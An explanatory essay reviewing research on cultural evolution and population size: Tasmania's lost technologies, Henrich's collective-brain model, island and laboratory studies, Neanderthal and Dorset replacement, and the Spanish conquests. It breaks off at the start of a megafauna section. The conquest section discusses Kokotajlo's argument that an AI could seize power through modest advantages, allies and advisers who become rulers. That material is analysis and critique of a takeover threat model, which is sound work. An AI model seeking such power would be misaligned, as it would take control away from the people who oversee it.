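People first walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, across land that now lies under Bass Strait. The sea cut the land bridge between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The gap was around 60 km wide at first and widened to about 200 km over the following millennia, while Tasmania shrank from 115,000 to 67,800 square kilometres. Jones estimated that 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived.

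The Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks. Aboriginal Australians across Bass Strait had nearly all of the same tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. The Tasmanians' ancestors may never have had boomerangs or spear-throwers, so this contrast doesn't prove that they lost technology. Only the archaeological record can show that, and the evidence is much stronger for some claimed losses than for others.

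Bone tools are the clearest case of a technology lost in Tasmania. Tasmanians were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had vanished. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept this loss but regard it as the only certain one. They also doubt that bone tools were difficult to make. Tasmanians made bone points by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, which is easier than weaving baskets, a skill they kept.

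The claim about clothing has no separate date because it depends on the bone tools. Wear marks suggest that people used some of these tools to make warm clothes from skins. Europeans later saw Tasmanians wearing wallaby skins tied over their shoulders, with grease and ochre on their bare skin, while people in southern Australia wore possum-skin cloaks. The archaeologist Ron Vanderwal argued that grease and ochre may have protected people better than clothing as the climate cooled. Henrich answers that the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place, wore sewn skins as well as grease.

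Fishing is the most famous loss and the most disputed. Jones calculated that fish supplied about a fifth of the meat Tasmanians ate between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago. Fish bones then became rarer, and none date from the last 3,800 years. Tasmanians still ate shellfish and crustaceans, but they refused the fish that European sailors offered them, apparently in disgust. Everett Bassett suggested in 2004 that the old bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. But his theory doesn't easily explain why seal bones stay in the record after fish bones disappear. Harry Allen thought it was sensible to give up fish, because seals and mutton birds were a better source of food at that latitude, but other peoples on cold coasts hunted seals and kept fishing.

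Some older accounts also say that Tasmanians could not make fire. Beth Gott reviewed the evidence in 2002 and cast serious doubt on this claim. At least some groups probably could make fire.

Other skills improved. Stone tools became smaller and finer, and people brought the material for them from further away. Tasmanians also mined ochre, made shell necklaces and passed on a large body of songs, dances and creation stories, many of which must have been harder to learn than making a bone point. Nothing in this record supports the "slow strangulation of the mind" that Jones once wrote of, and Henrich rejects the idea.

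The written evidence is also less reliable than it looks. Much of it comes from the journals George Augustus Robinson kept from 1829 to 1834, by which time colonists had killed or displaced much of the population. He was visiting people in the middle of a war and could easily have missed things they used to make. Scholars disagree about the boats, too. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the things Tasmanians made, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along by swimming beside them.

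### How a population can forget

In Henrich's model, *z* measures how well each person performs a skill, such as making nets. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. Two quantities determine whether the average skill rises or falls.

The first is how far the most skilled person is above the average. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with width β and a long tail on the high side. The most skilled of *N* people is then expected to be β ln *N* above the average, so people in a larger population have someone more skilled to copy.

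The second is how much the learners lose in copying. A learner's most likely result is α below the model's skill. But errors vary, and because of the long tail a few learners do much better than that, by luck or by a successful experiment. This brings the average result up by 0.577β, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the person they copied. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

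$$\Delta\bar z = \beta\ln N-(\alpha-0.577\beta) = -\alpha+\beta\,(0.577+\ln N)$$

Skill improves when this is positive, which requires more than this number of learners:

$$N^{*}=e^{\,\alpha/\beta-0.577}$$

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. Henrich starts from Jones's estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, assumes that men and women learned different crafts, and leaves out children and people too old to learn anything new. That leaves about 800 learners for any one skill. Here is what the equations give for skills of different difficulty:

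| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 83 | +2.26β |
| 7 | 616 | +0.26β |
| 8 | 1,674 | −0.74β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.74β |

The same 800 people would therefore get better at easy skills and worse at hard ones. Henrich uses this to explain why stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared. It also explains why a lost skill might not return. A gifted person could reinvent it, but copying errors would degrade it again if too few people were there to learn it.

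Because of the logarithm, each additional learner helps less than the one before. Going from 100 learners to 1,000 adds 2.3β per generation, and adding the same amount again takes another 9,000 learners. Small differences in difficulty have large effects, since each extra unit of α/β multiplies the number of learners needed by 2.7. Better teaching can therefore help more than a larger population. Cutting the difficulty of a skill from 9 to 7 has the same effect as multiplying the number of learners by about seven.

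The logarithm comes from Henrich's assumptions and isn't a general law. *Greater than the sum of its parts* describes a model in which separate populations invent things and then combine each other's inventions when they meet. In this model, small changes in population size have disproportionately large effects on the number of cultural traits.

Variation among learners helps in Henrich's model, even though most of it consists of mistakes. If everyone made the same error, β would be zero, the best person would be no better than the average, and adding people would not help. Copies of one AI system might have this problem. *N* counts everyone in contact, wherever they live. Many researchers now call such a population a collective brain, meaning one problem-solving system whose power depends on its size and on how well its members are connected. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* lists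 several other ways that population size and contact could improve technology. A larger population has more inventors, a tool is less likely to be lost when more people know how to make it, and groups that meet can combine their techniques.

The timing in Tasmania fits the model less well. At a difficulty of 9, average skill would fall by 1.74β per generation, which is more than the standard deviation of skill among individuals (1.28β). People would surely notice such a decline within a few generations. But Tasmanians kept making bone tools for more than 6,000 years after the sea cut them off. The model could still fit if bone tools were only slightly too hard for the population to maintain, or if the population fell slowly as the land shrank. It doesn't specify how badly people must perform a skill before they abandon it, so it would also fit many other dates.

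### Why small gains in accuracy matter

A simpler calculation shows why transmission fidelity, the chance that a skill passes correctly from one person to the next, has such a large effect. Suppose one person teaches another, who teaches another, and each learner gets the skill right with probability *p*. The expected number of learners up to and including the first who gets it wrong is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

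If *p* is 90%, the chain lasts 10 learners on average. At 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. A modest improvement in copying can therefore double how long a technique lasts, giving people twice as long to improve it or combine it with something else.

Having more learners can make up for poor copying here too. Suppose two people try to learn the skill in each generation, and either can teach both of the next pair. The skill disappears only when both fail to learn it. If each has a 90% chance of learning it, independently of the other, that happens once in 100 generations on average.

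Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated how longer-lived traits affect a whole culture. Each simulated group began with two of ten possible simple traits. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invented another of the ten, combined two traits it already had, modified one, or lost one, tending to lose the less useful traits first. The rate of loss most affected how much culture built up, followed by the rate of combination and then the rate of modification. The rate of invention had almost no effect.

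The paper's title slightly overstates what the simulation can support. Lewis and Laland varied the rate at which groups lost traits, on the grounds that accurate copying lowers it, but they did not simulate copying between individuals or include population size. Having more people who know a technique would also lower the rate of loss, so their result supports Henrich's hypothesis equally well.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports a simulation with a threshold for the fidelity of social learning. When most individuals already learned from others, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 85%. When most began by learning alone, it had to be close to 100%. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may have exaggerated this. People have also found ways to raise fidelity without changes to the brain. According to *Paradox of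 diversity in the collective brain*, these include breaking a task into easier steps and teaching it deliberately. In many hunter-gatherer societies, adults teach mainly by letting children watch, and compulsory schooling came only after the Industrial Revolution.

### Islands and hunter-gatherers

Tasmania is a single case, so researchers have looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) compares the fishing gear of ten Pacific island societies around the time of European contact. It counts both the kinds of tool and the working parts in each tool. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16.

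Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii's population was 250 times as large, but it had only five to six times as many kinds of tool, which is consistent with the number of kinds growing logarithmically with population. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had about 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, while Tikopia had 1,500 people and 22.

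*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a similar relationship in 40 small-scale farming and herding societies. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tool types and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts. The risk of food running out did not explain the variation. Neither study establishes whether larger populations led to more complex tools, because better tools can also feed more people.

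Hunter-gatherers don't show the same pattern. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only two supported an effect of population size, and both were about people who produced food. They add that larger societies have more specialists, who can spend longer mastering a hard craft, and neither of those two studies controlled for this.

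The main rival explanation is risk. People who might starve if a hunt fails have more reason to spend days on an elaborate harpoon than people who can find food easily. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), the anthropologist Dwight Read found that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools varied with a combination of risk and how often people moved camp. His best counterexamples are two Inuit groups in Greenland that had complex tools even though only a few hundred people in each were in contact with one another. *Expanding the causal menu*, a later review of explanations for human behavioural evolution, also reports that risk is a better predictor than population density among hunter-gatherers.

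One of Read's groups, the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, also supports the other side. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, and the survivors stopped making kayaks, fish spears and bows. They started again after Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and showed them how. A few hundred people had kept some complex tools for decades but lost others that they clearly wanted. Henrich gives a similar example from the Torres Islands in the Pacific, whose inhabitants must have arrived in seaworthy canoes but by the early twentieth century had only flimsy bamboo rafts.

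*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues to Vaesen and colleagues, argues that many of the studies that found no effect of population size measured the wrong population. A band of 300 that regularly meets its neighbours may belong to a network of thousands, so the band's size is a poor measure of how many people its members can learn from. This objection is reasonable, and it is why islands make a better test. It also makes the theory hard to refute on a continent unless researchers measure contact between groups independently of the tools the theory is supposed to explain.

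Henrich himself offers two comparisons in which isolation seems to matter more than population size. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with larger populations to the north. Their arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. The Tiwi, on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland and tied with the Tasmanians for last in Wendell Oswalt's ranking of the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples. There were about 5,500 Tiwi, more than Jones's estimate for Tasmania, but they lived in the tropics, where the risk hypothesis also predicts simple tools.

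### Small groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of cause and effect because the experimenter sets the group size. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people play a computer game in which they made arrowheads, which were fairly simple, and fishing nets, which took more steps. Every player first saw how to make both. Larger groups were better at keeping both skills, while small ones often lost the ability to make a good net. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that the experiment tests whether a group can maintain a complex technology, not whether it can develop one.

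Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues ran two experiments in 2014, each with ten generations of learners. Some learners could study the work of five people from the previous generation and others only one. In the first experiment, they had to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. Performance improved over the generations only when learners had five people to study. The second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots, and the skill declined faster when learners had only one person to study. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone who had five people to study did better than everyone who had one.

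*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result from a paper-plane experiment. People who could study one earlier plane made planes that flew further over the generations, but people who could study two or four made no progress, even though they had better planes available to copy. The researchers suspect that participants could not keep so many designs in mind and so failed to pick out the best one. People who practised alone improved about as much as those with one plane to study, so culture may have added little to a task this easy.

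Too much contact may also be harmful. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people build virtual objects in groups that included computer-controlled learners. Groups made more complex objects than any individual could in the same time, and they did best when they were large but only partly connected. If everyone can see everyone else's work, they may all settle on the same early success and stop exploring alternatives. Individual reasoning was also important to the inventions, as Pinker would expect.

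On balance, the experiments support an effect of group size, and *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such work, reaches the same conclusion. But a few students learning for minutes from one to sixteen people is very different from 800 Tasmanians learning over a lifetime. Each extra person makes the most difference in groups as small as those in the experiments.

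### Who people really copy

Henrich's critics also attack his assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. He defends it by arguing that it makes skills easier to retain, since a population whose learners copied less skilled people would lose skills even faster. Vaesen and colleagues reply that the link between population size and skill disappears if people copy only their parents or do what most others do, and they cite several studies of small societies in which children learn mainly from their parents.

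Henrich's original paper already allowed for some learning from parents. If people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, he finds that skill changes *p* times as fast but the threshold stays the same. That result, however, depends on children losing nothing on average when they learn from their parents. If they lose as much as they would with anyone else, the benefit of copying the best shrinks and the loss does not:

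$$\Delta\bar z = p\,\beta\ln N-(\alpha-0.577\beta)$$

With *p* = 1/2 and a difficulty of 7, the population would need about 379,000 learners instead of 616. That estimate is probably too high, because children have years to learn from their parents and may copy them more accurately. Henrich and colleagues also argue that people in small societies learn from their parents first and switch only if they see someone more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Still, the threshold is much more sensitive to how people learn than the original paper implies.

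*Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) objects that the model needs implausibly skilled individuals. One can see why from the worked example, in which the best of 4,550 people would have to be 8.4β above the average, or about 6.6 standard deviations. If skill followed a normal distribution, the best of that many people would be only about 3.7 standard deviations above average. Henrich found similar results with another distribution, the logistic, but it also has a long tail.

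Vaesen and colleagues also have a more practical objection. Suppose a population loses some of its best net makers and its catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90. In the model, this starts a decline towards simpler methods. But people could practise more, trade with their neighbours or eat something else, and 90 fish might be enough for a smaller population.

Henrich and colleagues answered most of these points in 2016, but they left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. They are right that a general theory can survive without one of its examples. But on the existing evidence, Tasmania is a weak case for a population-size effect, because the only tool that both sides agree was lost was easy to make.

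### The same brains with different tools

Tasmania is stronger evidence that technology can differ without a difference in intelligence than that it depends on population size. People on the two sides of Bass Strait came from the same ancestors and ended up with very different toolkits, whether the Tasmanians lost boomerangs or never had them. Henrich cites a study that found only slight genetic drift between Tasmanians and Aboriginal people in Victoria. Nobody has found a difference in intelligence that could explain the gap, and none of the competing explanations, which include isolation, risk and local food, relies on one. The Polar Inuit are an even clearer case, because they lost and regained the kayak within about forty years.

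A simple toolkit is therefore not enough to infer that its makers had simple minds. This is a problem for inferring intelligence directly from power, which the dominance argument comes close to doing when it attributes human control over other species to human brains. Henrich even suggests that group size might explain some of the differences between Neanderthals' tools and those of modern humans.

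But the model also leaves a large role for mental differences between species, because α and β depend partly on how well individuals learn. Suppose that a skill has a difficulty of 7 for humans and 14 for an ape that copies less accurately. Humans would need 616 learners in contact with one another to keep improving the skill, and the apes would need about 675,000. No ape has ever lived in a community close to that size. A difference in learning that looks modest in a single lesson could therefore determine whether a species accumulates technology at all.

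## Human populations that were replaced or conquered

Bass Strait separated the Tasmanians from their better-equipped neighbours, so the two groups never competed for land, and it is unknown how much the difference in tools would have mattered. Other populations did compete for territory, and in several cases one side lost nearly everything, even though its members were probably about as intelligent as the winners.

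### Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, as modern humans spread. Their brains averaged roughly 1,400 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,350 in people today. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Henrich says that larger brains usually go with better problem-solving in primates, so the people who replaced the Neanderthals may have been less able individually. But brain size doesn't clearly show which group was more able individually, because modern humans of that period also had larger brains than people do now, and Neanderthals had heavier bodies, which usually go with larger brains.

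Neanderthal brains may have been organised differently from those of modern humans. Neanderthal skulls were long and low, while ours are rounder. In 2018 Takanori Kochiyama and colleagues digitally reshaped scans of living people's brains to fit fossil skulls, and concluded that Neanderthals had a relatively smaller cerebellum. To do this, they had to assume that Neanderthal brains were arranged much like ours. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues found that the modern human version of a gene called TKTL1 leads to more of the cells that produce neurons. Critics replied that some living people carry the Neanderthal version. Neanderthals may have thought differently from modern humans, but nobody has shown that they reasoned worse.

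The evidence that there were few Neanderthals is much stronger. In 2024 Liming Li and colleagues used DNA to estimate an effective population of about 2,400, a measure of genetic diversity that is usually well below the true headcount. A Neanderthal woman from Siberia had parents as closely related as half-siblings. Ludovic Slimak and colleagues, also in 2024, described a late Neanderthal from Mandrin Cave in France whose lineage had been genetically isolated for about 50,000 years, although other Neanderthals lived within reach. If technology depends on how many people can learn from one another, as in the collective brain model, small, isolated populations alone could explain why Neanderthal tools changed so slowly.

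Modern humans were slow to replace Neanderthals. They had reached the Middle East by 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals lived there afterwards. A group of modern humans who apparently had bows and arrows used Mandrin Cave about 54,000 years ago, and then Neanderthals returned. Modern humans were in Germany by about 47,000 years ago. Neanderthal DNA makes up 1–2% of the genome of people outside Africa today, and most of it comes from interbreeding between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago, according to a 2024 analysis by Leonardo Iasi and colleagues. Tom Higham and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the two populations overlapped in Europe for between 2,600 and 5,400 years.

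Over that much time, a slight advantage would have been enough. Suppose that modern humans' numbers grew by 5% per generation relative to the Neanderthals'. The number of generations they would need to go from 1% of the combined population to 99% is

$$\frac{\ln(99\times 99)}{\ln 1.05}\approx 188$$

or roughly 5,000 years. Better clothing or a few more surviving infants could have made that difference. A 2016 model by William Gilpin and colleagues shows how culture could do it: even a small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population if its culture was sufficiently more advanced.

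Modern humans may have replaced the Neanderthals without having any advantage over them. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) modelled bands of both species that died out and replaced one another at random. In a simple version of this idea, a region holds 100 bands, five of them modern human, and each band that dies out is replaced by an offshoot of a randomly chosen band. The Neanderthals then have a 95% chance of eventually holding the whole region. But new modern humans keep arriving from Africa, and no Neanderthals go the other way. After 45 incursions of this size, the Neanderthals' chance of surviving is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. Andrea Amadei and colleagues (2025) modelled interbreeding and found that repeated small migrations gradually dilute the Neanderthals' genes until no distinct population remains.

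In 2019, Krist Vaesen, who also criticized Henrich's Tasmania model, went further with colleagues and simulated Neanderthal populations without any modern humans. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population, of 50 individuals. But when they added the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population and random variation in births and deaths, populations of every size they tried could die out within 10,000 years.

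Living in small groups could have led Neanderthals to extinction without competition, but they had lived that way for a very long time, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had died out by chance just as modern humans arrived. A severe cold spell occurred around the time they disappeared, but they had survived others. The most likely explanation is that modern humans took land and food from a population that was already fragile. It is still unknown why modern humans had the advantage. Henrich suggests institutions that connected distant groups, and says that some researchers credit projectile weapons.

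### Whether human brains have shrunk

Henrich also tells Patel that human brains have been shrinking for the last 10,000 years, and that people have been "getting dumber" as a result. He thinks that once a society has specialists, each person needs to know less, so evolution no longer favours such large brains. He compares this to ants, whose brains shrink when a species evolves specialised castes.

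Maciej Henneberg reported in 1988 that men's skulls had lost about a tenth of their volume in that period. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed nearly a thousand skulls and dated the decline much later, to about 3,000 years ago. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no decline. They pointed out that more than half of the skulls came from the last century or so, and only 23 came from the period when the shrinkage supposedly happened. They think human brain size has been stable for about 300,000 years.

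Even if Henneberg was right, people need not have become much less intelligent. Henrich puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at only 0.24. Losing a tenth of brain size is a drop of roughly one standard deviation, so if the same correlation held over time, average IQ would fall by less than four points. Henrich also reports that IQ scores have risen by about 30 points since 1900, which he attributes to people adapting to modern institutions. It is more certain that human power increased enormously over a 10,000-year period in which nobody has found any growth in the brain.

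### The Dorset and the Thule

Henrich's clearest example of a better-equipped people replacing another comes from the Arctic. The Dorset lived in what is now northern Canada and Greenland for about 2,000 years. The Thule, ancestors of today's Inuit, then spread east from Alaska. Henrich credits them with "a whole package" of advantages: dog sleds, boats for whaling, bows and arrows, and social practices that kept distant groups in contact. The Dorset had no bows, and Henrich says the Thule exterminated them. He says the Dorset had probably started with better technology and lost it as they spread out and their languages diverged.

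Archaeology supports much of his account of the equipment. The Dorset's ancestors in the region had bows and drills, and the Dorset gave up both. They also kept few dogs, if any. Isolation could explain these losses, but a bow is most useful for hunting on land, and the Dorset relied heavily on seals and walruses, so they may have had less use for it.

It is much less certain that the Thule exterminated the Dorset. Archaeologists used to date the Thule migration to about 1000 AD, but many now put it in the thirteenth century, by which time the Dorset had already left much of the Arctic. Robert Park has argued that the two peoples may hardly have met, and that the Thule could have picked up the Dorset objects found in their houses at abandoned sites. Radiocarbon dates that Max Friesen published from Victoria Island suggest some overlap. Inuit oral tradition also describes a strong but shy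 people, the Tuniit, whom Inuit ancestors drove away, and many scholars identify the Tuniit with the Dorset.

In 2014 Maanasa Raghavan and colleagues found that the Dorset and their predecessors were a single, long-isolated population that vanished about 700 years ago. They detected some interbreeding with the ancestors of the Inuit, but it may have happened much earlier and further west. On this evidence the two peoples probably met in a few places, but no known battlefield or mass grave shows how the Dorset died out. There is good evidence that the Thule package let people fill the Arctic within a century or two, but little evidence that they did it by conquest.

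### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The Spanish conquests are far better documented, and they were fast. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses them to argue that an AI could take over much of the world with only modestly better technology and strategy than its opponents. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says he is answering people who assume that an AI starting in a laboratory with few resources would need "god-like" abilities to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

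Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital and took the emperor hostage. He then left to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and added its survivors to his own. The Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, drove him out on 30 June 1520, inflicting heavy losses, but he returned with a much larger army of allies and took the city in August 1521.

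Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. He invited the emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed him, and ruled through him for months before killing him. Pizarro then ruled through other Incas. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco. The Spanish did not control the whole region until 1572.

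Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but in 1513 he failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Albuquerque's success when he says that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513.

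Kokotajlo thinks better weapons cannot be the whole explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience rather than talent. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, but neither the Aztec nor the Inca emperor had dealt with invaders from another continent. In his talk, he describes conquest as persuading people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a small force can grow.

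He probably underrates the technology. Steel, horses and disciplined infantry with pikes had been used in Europe and Asia since ancient times but were unknown in the Americas, so local armies had no tactics for dealing with them. He is right that none of this made the Spanish invincible. Many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

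### Who conquered whom

Historians have a more basic objection. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Jason Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests and says that scholars have spent centuries asking the misleading question of how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies fought in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so Spaniards made up about 1% of the attacking army. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that local people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spanish were important but secondary. According to Dyck, Restall later criticised his own phrase "native allies" because local leaders often began these alliances themselves.

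This undermines the image of 500 men beating millions, but it doesn't refute Kokotajlo, because he describes gaining power through other people's armies. Even the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, did not inherit the empire, though they were treated better than most. The Spanish 1% ended up in charge partly because they could keep bringing in soldiers, horses and weapons by sea. Rival cities may also have found it easier to accept outsiders as leaders than to accept one another.

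The Spanish also took over existing institutions. People who discussed Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that conquerors initially worked through local elites and kept the old systems of tribute and forced labour. In many places, then, the top rulers changed within a few years, but detailed control took generations. Restall calls it a myth that the conquest was soon complete, and Dyck notes that the Kaqchikel Maya, who had helped the Spanish in Guatemala, later rebelled twice.

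Where there was no empire to take over, small expeditions often failed. Kokotajlo estimates that half a dozen to a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four members of his expedition are known to have survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases selectively, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But both were centralised states with discontented subjects, so his argument applies best to states of that kind.

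### How much disease explains

Matthew Barnett and others objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Europeans brought smallpox and other infections to people who had no immunity, killing a large share of the population over the following century. In response, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this caveat after reading three histories of the conquests.

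The timing in Mexico partly supports him. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa 1994) shows that smallpox arrived with Narváez's fleet in April or May 1520 and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. By then Cortés had already captured one emperor, won over the Tlaxcalans and been thrown out of the city, so disease cannot explain how he got that far.

Smallpox may well explain how Cortés won the second time. Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had expelled the Spanish, died of it after 80 days in power, only weeks before Cortés renewed his attack. A new Mexica ruler normally secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them, and Cuitlahuac's young successor had no chance to do so. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies, including the Tlaxcalan leader Maxixcatzin. Cortés wrote that local people then asked him to appoint their new chiefs. He may have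 exaggerated how welcome this was, since he was justifying himself to the king of Spain, but an epidemic that spared most of the Spanish would have left them well placed to choose local leaders.

Nobody knows how many people died in that first epidemic. McCaa rejects both the claim that it was as mild as smallpox in Europe and the claim that it killed half the population, and favours something in between. Barnett and Kokotajlo disagree about how much such losses weaken a state. Kokotajlo argued that even a 90% loss would only reduce the odds the Spanish overcame from 10,000 to one to 1,000 to one. Barnett replied that a society that has lost 90% of its people can hardly function, so its remaining numbers are a poor measure of its strength. McCaa's evidence suggests that both were wrong to focus on the share of people who died, because even a much smaller loss could be decisive if it removed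 the people who held an alliance together.

It is uncertain whether European disease reached Peru before Pizarro did. Historians widely blame smallpox for the death of the emperor Huayna Capac, which led to the civil war between his sons (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, *Why Blame Smallpox?*, 2013). The Interamerican Institute argues that his symptoms better fit bartonellosis, a local disease spread by sand flies. The first direct evidence of smallpox among the Inca, reported in CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*, doesn't settle the question. It comes from two people buried in northern Chile. Archaeology's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came from Europe* (2026) dates the remains to between 1492 and 1631, so the two could have died before Pizarro arrived or long after.

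Kokotajlo points out that Albuquerque had no help from epidemics, but Albuquerque mostly held ports that his ships could supply, which is much easier than ruling Mexico. ICT reports that Restall attributes the Aztec defeat to a combination of disease, local political rivalries and Spanish steel. Restall's explanation fits the evidence better than Kokotajlo's final position, which gives disease too little weight.

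### Advantages other than intelligence

The Spanish conquest of the Mexica and the Thule replacement of the Dorset can be explained without supposing that the Spaniards or the Thule were more intelligent. A large gap in power is therefore weak evidence of a gap in individual intelligence, as is a simple toolkit. This counts against premise 2 of the dominance argument, but less so when the comparison is with gorillas, because gorillas could not learn to make steel however much contact they had with people.

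People with ordinary human brains overthrew an empire in two years, so an AI might not have to be superintelligent to do something similar. It might only need to know more than its opponents, coordinate better and find people willing to help it. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

The Spanish conquered quickly, but they used steel and cavalry that Europe and Asia had taken thousands of years to develop. Cortés only had to bring them across an ocean. An AI would also have to get its advantage from somewhere and keep it long enough to use it. When American warships arrived in Japan in 1853, the Japanese were far behind in military technology, but they caught up over the following decades and nobody conquered them. The Incas were learning too. Covey, one of the historians Dyck reviews,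 describes how they captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, but by then the Spanish already held Cuzco.

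## The extinction of large animals in the Pleistocene

Hunter-gatherers settled the Americas without the steel, ships and horses that the Spanish brought thousands of years later. If David Chapman is right that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees until a few thousand years ago, these people had very little power. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, he attributes the later change to cultural evolution rather than an increase in innate intelligence. People would then have had brains like ours for nearly all of their history without dominating anything, which would be a problem for premise 2 of the dominance argument.

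Another commenter develops the same idea by noting that *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, farming 12,000, cities 9,000 and writing 5,000, and wonders whether people from the first 90% of that history would seem much more intelligent to us than chimpanzees. A third replies that this badly underrates hunter-gatherers, who already depended on cooking, grinding and other skills they had to learn from one another.

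The extinction of megafauna (large animals, usually those above about 45 kg) is the best test of Chapman's claim. Much of the world's megafauna died out in the last 50,000 years, mostly before people built cities. If people were responsible, hunter-gatherers had a power over other species that chimpanzees have never had.

### What died out, and where

*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed at least 1,000 kg on average. Only 11 survived to 1000 AD: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two relatives of cattle. Those that died out included mammoths, giant ground sloths and rhinoceros-sized marsupials. Many smaller animals, such as horses and camels in North America, also disappeared, as did predators such as sabre-toothed cats. In total, 134 mammal species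 weighing 100 kg or more died out, and only 14 of them lived solely on islands.

The losses came at very different times in different places:

| Region | Severity | Main period of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia | Moderate | Spread over a long time, some much earlier |
| Northern Eurasia | More severe | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by region |
| North and South America | Severe | From 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 years ago |
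| Australia and New Guinea | Nearly total | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| Antilles | Severe | About 4,000 years ago |
| Madagascar | Severe | About 1,000 years ago |
| New Zealand | Severe | About 600 years ago |

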